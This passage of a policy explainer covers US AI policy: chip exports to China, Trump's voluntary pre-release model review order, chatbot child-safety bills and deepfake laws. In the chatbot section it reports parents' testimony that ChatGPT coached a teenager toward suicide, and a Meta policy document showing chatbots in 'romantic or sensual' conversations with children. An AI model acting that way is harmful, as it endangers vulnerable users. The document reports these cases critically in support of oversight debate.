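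Warren and Rounds were more concerned with where the chips are. The United States can inspect a computing cluster on its own soil, protect it from theft and cut off a customer. It has much less control over a cluster abroad, even in a friendly country, and the owner may rent it to a Chinese company. Their approach would keep the largest clusters at home and set security rules for the rest. It could be combined with either of the other two policies, since it leaves open which chips to sell to China directly. It would burden American companies that want to build abroad and the countries that want to host them, as the seven Republican senators had complained.

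### How much the chips help China

There is better evidence that the chips help Chinese AI companies than that they help China's military. Moolenaar's committee says H20s were "instrumental" in enabling R1, a free reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The H20's main strength is its high-bandwidth memory, which matters most for inference, or running a trained model. Reasoning models need a lot of inference because they work through a problem at length before answering. Moolenaar feared that cheap computing power would let China give away good models until they became "the global standard".

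Executives at leading American AI companies similarly told Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, that the H200 would bring new competition from companies such as Alibaba. These executives have an interest in avoiding that competition, but there is similar evidence from the Chinese side. The Business Times (November 2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

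The committee says the H20 reversal "may" advance the Chinese military's AI. Hawks in Washington gave the same warning about the H200, according to The Express Tribune's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The warning is plausible because the same chips can run military and civilian software, but none of these accounts describes a weapon or military system that depended on them.

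Two Bloomberg reports published within hours of each other can both be true, though they seem to disagree about how far ahead the H200 is. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), a person familiar with the decision says Trump saw less risk because Huawei already sold AI systems with comparable performance. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) puts the chip "at least a generation ahead" of China's best technology. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them in a system, but this takes more electricity and more of the chips that China struggles to produce. A comparable system therefore doesn't show that China has comparable computing power overall.

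### Whether a ban speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Oelofse (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* that Huang called the controls "a failure" because Chinese companies were turning to local technology. Rhodium Group, which does not sell chips, partly agrees, saying the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

Selling chips to China doesn't necessarily slow its drive to make its own. Ruwitch reported from China in December 2025 that its chip industry was still "hustling" to overcome the controls even though Trump was loosening them (*In the shadow of U.S. export controls*, 2025). Beijing's order against buying from Nvidia also came while sales were legal. China seems to want its own chips under either policy, so a ban probably affects how fast it gets them more than whether it tries. By November 2026, some policymakers felt misled by the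 claim that sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking, according to an interview with Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, relayed by EconoTimes in *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

To make more chips, Huawei needs factories as well as customers, and the factories need tools made by a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies. In October 2025 the House China committee reported that Chinese companies had spent about $38 billion in 2024 on tools from the five biggest suppliers, and called for broader limits on such sales. Tool controls are the natural answer to Huang's objection that a chip ban sends buyers to Huawei, because Huawei can't serve them all if its suppliers can't expand. In the spring of 2026 the U.S. government asked several American toolmakers to halt shipments to Chinese chip factories, according to Hoodline.

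### Whether licenses can be enforced

A license requirement works only if the seller knows who will end up using the chip. Subsidiaries were a fairly simple case because a company's parent is usually on record. Smuggling is harder to catch, and renting computing time may not involve an export to China. A Chinese company that rents time in a Malaysian data center never receives a chip, so the May guidance didn't cover it.

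The administration was working on a rule about renting chips by late August 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that the administration issued the rule on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Companies now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule came sixteen months after Warren and Rounds sent their letter, and it partly provides the security rules they wanted for data centers abroad.

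The rule came out days after Huang had resigned. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later. On 30 November the company announced that firms renting out its chips would have to use a tool to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). This check would have been useful years earlier, and it leaves much of the policing to companies that earn money from the customers they are checking.

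### The defense bill

Congress has been trying to write its own limits into the annual defense bill, which House leaders had failed to use for preemption a year earlier. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered a move in July to add three export control measures. Moolenaar called for quick passage when he responded to Huang's resignation (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day.

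Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December. Its main chip provision, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

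Trump had already promised to keep Nvidia's top chips out of China when he approved the H200, so the ban would barely change what Nvidia can sell there now. But it would stop him from allowing Blackwell sales as part of a later deal with Beijing, as Lutnick suggested he had done with the H20. The H200 falls below the ban's threshold, so the Commerce Department could keep approving its sale case by case.

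## Model testing, child safety and deepfakes

Nvidia needs a license to sell advanced chips to China, but no federal law requires AI companies to submit new models for testing before public release. In a June 2026 order, President Trump only asked companies to do so. Parents and senators have a similar dispute with the companies over chatbots that children use. Congress already requires websites to remove sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, within 48 hours of a victim's report.

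### The order Trump pulled

The administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws that had been in software for decades. Software maintainers can fix such flaws, but hackers can use them to break in, so Anthropic limited the model's release, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing, and the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

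Trump called off his AI order hours before the signing ceremony. The next day, Shapero and Nazzaro (2026) reported in *What Trump's switch on AI order says about WH divides* that The Hill had obtained a draft, under which companies could volunteer their models for government testing for up to 90 days before release. Trump told reporters that he "really thought it could've been a blocker" in the race with China. He had reportedly spoken to David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI czar in March, and to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The draft said testing was not mandatory, but a former White House official, speaking anonymously, asked The Hill, "what is to say it stays that way?"

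The newsletter's description of Silicon Valley as holding "sway at the top" is too broad, because the industry was divided. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored the voluntary system.

The White House was also divided. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays a Politico account of three camps, including Sacks's allies, who wanted the lightest regulation, and another group that urged caution. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted little regulation but an early look at new models. The draft order was close to what they wanted. A senior official insisted to Politico that the order was only "postponed", which turned out to be true.

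Shapero and Nazzaro both signed the newsletter, but The Hill's full report that followed, *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026), appears under Nazzaro's name.

### What the June order does

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. Companies can now give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Federal agencies must also develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities, strengthen the government's defenses and set up a clearinghouse to review and share information about software vulnerabilities.

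Early access and the clearinghouse could work together. If a new model finds a flaw in software that power companies use, the clearinghouse can warn them, and they can fix it before hackers get the model. Thirty days is enough to patch a website, but a hospital or a utility may need longer to update its equipment. The draft's 90 days would have given them more time, but could also have delayed access for people who would use the model to find and fix flaws.

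Reporters disagree about how much Trump changed the draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* calls the order "significantly pared-back", with what look like major concessions to industry. A WIRED report, which a University of Georgia site reposted as *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, found few substantive changes apart from the shorter review. WIRED also wrote that the draft "would have required" companies to provide access, which conflicts with The Hill's account of a voluntary process. Shapero's headline, as listed on QOSHE, calls the order "scaled-back", which fits either account because Trump cut the maximum review period by two-thirds.

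### Voluntary review or mandatory testing

A voluntary review can start immediately, without Congress. Biden's 2023 order required developers to share their own test results, but it relied on a Korean War-era defense production law, and Trump could revoke it on his own. Voluntary review also limits the damage if the government is slow. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called testing a "reasonable idea" but warned that long government scrutiny could have a "very large cost to innovation and speed".

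A voluntary system is weak because it covers only the companies that agree to take part. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, but a less cautious company could release an equally capable model without telling anyone. If hackers used that model to attack hospitals and utilities, the victims would have had no say in its release. A company that waits 30 days may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law would make American rivals wait too, but not Chinese ones, which was Trump's objection to the draft.

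In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority and still "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Trump signed a version a week after they wrote that, but their criticism still applies because a few more calls could end the signed version.

There is a stronger case for mandatory than for voluntary testing of the small number of models that can do serious damage. Congress could address concerns about delay by giving the government a deadline, after which the company could release the model unless testers had found a serious danger. Congress would also have to decide who could block a release, since a bad test result doesn't prevent one under a voluntary system.

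The June 2026 House draft would have required outside audits of large developers, but Congress had passed no general AI law by early December, so federal review before release is still voluntary. Trump seems unlikely to ask for more. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that by September Trump had "largely waved aside AI concerns as fearmongering".

Senator Adam Schiff's Pentagon bill, which Shapero covered on 8 June, would legally require the military to involve a human when it uses AI that acts wholly or partly on its own. About five weeks earlier, her newsletter had covered deals between eight major AI firms and the Pentagon for its classified systems. A company can ask for a similar limit in its contract, but the Pentagon can then buy from another company, whereas a law would apply whichever supplier it chose.

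### The poll of Republican voters

A week before the canceled ceremony, Shapero reported on a poll in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The polling firm Morning Consult had surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The full questionnaire is in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). One question asked which approach voters would prefer for overseeing advanced AI systems:

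| Answer offered | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent security testing "required by law for the most advanced AI systems" | 71% |
| Companies "should voluntarily test their own systems for risks" | 17% |
| Release with no testing standards, mandatory or voluntary | 12% |

The margin of error is 4 points, so sampling error can't explain a result this lopsided. The wording is a bigger problem, because the only voluntary option has companies testing themselves, whereas Trump's order has the government testing models that companies volunteer. The poll therefore can't show that Republicans would choose a legal requirement over the order he signed. In an earlier question, 77 percent of the same voters supported a plan Trump was considering for federal testing before release, but the question didn't specify whether the testing would be voluntary or mandatory.

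The order of the questions probably helped as well. Before this one, the pollsters had asked voters about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, and had told them in another question that Trump himself wanted some safeguards, but had not mentioned any cost.

Support looks weaker when a pollster mentions competition with China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes another survey that month, which asked people to choose between safety and beating China. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, at 42 percent each. Among his other voters, 54 percent put safety first even if China developed AI faster. In June, after the order, 64 percent of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they would support a "formal review process" before release, the Miami Herald reported. That question didn't mention China either.

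These polls are good evidence that a Republican politician could support mandatory testing without shocking Republican voters. They are much weaker evidence that those voters would accept slower progress to get it or change their vote over it.

### Chatbots and children

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots had driven their children to suicide or self-harm. One was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April. Raine (2025) testified in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching [Adam] towards suicide". He and his wife are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. No report by Shapero on the hearing has been found.

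The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, wanted companies to face such lawsuits. He said they were "not going to change their ways" until they had to answer to a jury, according to IAPP. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared chatbots to a defective car and criticized companies for making parents responsible for knowing how their children use the product. Many senators recalled that Congress had tried and failed to regulate social media, Newstalk ZB reported.

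OpenAI, Meta and Character Technology, the company behind Character.AI, told NPR they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer, according to The Public's Radio. A month after the hearing, Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters and see which topics came up. The Hill's *Meta adding AI chatbot safety features for teens* has no confirmed author, but The Hill credits Shapero with that day's newsletter about the announcement.

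Meta's controls had two large gaps. Parents had to know about the chats and switch them off, which is the burden Blumenthal objected to, and Meta's general AI assistant would stay available to teenagers either way. The company had also drawn criticism that year for an internal policy document with examples of chatbots having "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were mistakes and removed them. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the controls an "insufficient, reactive concession" in AM 920 The Answer's *Meta adds parental controls for AI-teen interactions*. Although the controls would arrive sooner than a federal law, he complained that families would have to wait months for them.

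Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. It would ban AI companions, meaning chatbots that act as a friend or partner, for anyone under 18. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and make it a crime for companies to offer minors chatbots that solicit or produce sexual content, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. QOSHE's list of Shapero's work covers that day but has no article on the bill.

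To keep minors out, the bill would require companies to check the age of every user, including adults. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that this infringes on free speech, and that for minors the bill amounts to "a ban to keep them off chatbots entirely". ITIF is a think tank with funding from technology companies. Hawley denies that the bill bans children from chatbots. Newsom raised a similar objection in October 2025, when he vetoed a California bill because he thought its "broad restrictions" could lead to a total ban for children. He signed a narrower bill that requires protocols on suicide and self-harm and repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

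In April 2026, Ted Cruz introduced a milder rival federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, with Schiff and two other senators. Tech Policy Press describes consent requirements, transparency duties for companies, and parental controls that vary with the child's age. The bill would in effect make every company offer controls like those Meta offered voluntarily. Companies would not be able to drop these controls, but a child whose parents never open the settings would get less protection than under the GUARD Act.

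The parents' testimony is strong evidence that chatbots can fail badly with a vulnerable child, though not of how often this happens. A duty to handle talk of suicide safely, like California's, seems justified even if such cases are rare, because the harm is so severe and the duty takes little away from other users. A ban on companion chatbots takes away much more, so it needs better evidence of how they affect the typical teenager.

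The full Senate had not yet voted on the GUARD Act in late June 2026, according to ITIF. Hawley has demanded that the majority leader, John Thune, hold a vote and has threatened to force one, Alexandra Koch reported for Fox News. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The Hill published *Deepfakes raise alarm about AI in elections* that spring. Its author is unconfirmed, and no article on election deepfakes with Shapero's byline has turned up. The article describes how an Arizona newsletter made a fake video of Senate candidate Kari Lake to show readers how convincing such videos had become. In Georgia, a state representative who supported a bill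 to ban deceptive deepfakes from political messages played his colleagues a fake recording of the bill's opponents endorsing it.

Technology companies had pledged to combat AI fakes in that year's elections. Some states preferred legal requirements, and Wisconsin had just passed a law requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI. Neither pledges nor disclosure laws do much about an anonymous caller who ignores them. Jonathan Mehta Stein of California Common Cause, a watchdog group, was more worried about local elections, where there might be no reporter to expose a fake. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who was tracking deepfakes, pointed out that a politician caught on a real recording can now "cry 'fake'". A ban on fakes wouldn't solve that problem and might make the politician's excuse sound more official.

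Political deepfakes are also hard to ban without banning satire. One of the Georgia lawmakers whose voice was in the fake recording still opposed the bill, calling it an attack on "memes" and free speech.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress agreed much more easily on sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, passed the House 409 to 2 in April 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. Trump signed it on 19 May. No report by Shapero on the act has turned up.

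The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, real or AI-generated, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Social media and similar sites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request and take steps to delete copies.

Cruz said the case of Elliston Berry inspired the bill. Fortune (2025) reports that she was 14 when somebody made a deepfake of her, and that Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove it.

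Critics mostly accepted the aim and objected to the removal rule. In The Washington Post, Lia Holland of the digital rights group Fight for the Future compared the rule to the copyright law that lets people demand the removal of material they say they own. She predicted that people would use false reports to remove legitimate content they disliked. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about "weaponized enforcement" by a partisan Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump had told Congress, "I'm going to use this bill for myself." The Heritage Foundation's *The Best Solution to Deepfake Images* took this as recognition that anyone could become a victim. But Trump then complained that people treat him badly online, which has little to do with intimate images and makes Branum's worry more reasonable.

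Supporters can reply that the act covers only intimate images, and that a victim can't wait for a court while copies spread. That is a good defense of the criminal part, which has an exception for matters of public concern, but a weaker one of the removal rule. Unlike the copyright law, the Take It Down Act gives people no formal way to contest a removal. Sites are safe from lawsuits if they wrongly delete something in good faith, but can face the FTC if they wrongly leave an image up. With two days to decide, many sites will simply delete. Holland thought "a few minor corrections" would have fixed the bill, and a right to contest removals could have been one of them without making victims wait.

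Sites have had to comply with the removal duty since 19 May 2026, after a year to prepare, and the FTC can seek fines from those that ignore it. The number of FTC cases will be poor evidence about censorship, because the agency can punish a site for leaving an image up but not for taking too much down. Figures from the sites on how many removal requests they receive, and how many are false, would be much better evidence.

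### Why Congress passed this law and not the others

*House Passes Take It Down Act to Combat Revenge Porn and Deepfakes* (Luckey, 2025) describes the act as the first significant law on internet content to get through Congress since 2018. Its powerful supporters included Cruz, a committee chairman, and Melania Trump, who lobbied for it at the Capitol. Chatbot bills also have sympathetic victims and support from both parties, but the GUARD Act hasn't become law despite a unanimous committee vote.

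The act's demands on companies probably matter more. A site loses almost nothing by removing a reported image, and Meta supported the bill. A company loses users if it has to turn away everyone under 18, and it loses time to competitors if it has to wait for a government test. Many states had already banned sexual deepfakes or revenge porn, so Congress was extending a rule that few people opposed. It didn't have to settle whether federal law should replace stricter state laws, the question that has held up broader AI bills.

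Lawmakers could also agree on what the harm was. Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina, told The Hill in 2024 that the goal should be to "address harms, not technology". Publishing a sexual fake of a 14-year-old is wrong whatever software made it. Testing a frontier model means looking for harm that hasn't happened yet, and Congress would have to decide how much delay to accept before anyone has been hurt.
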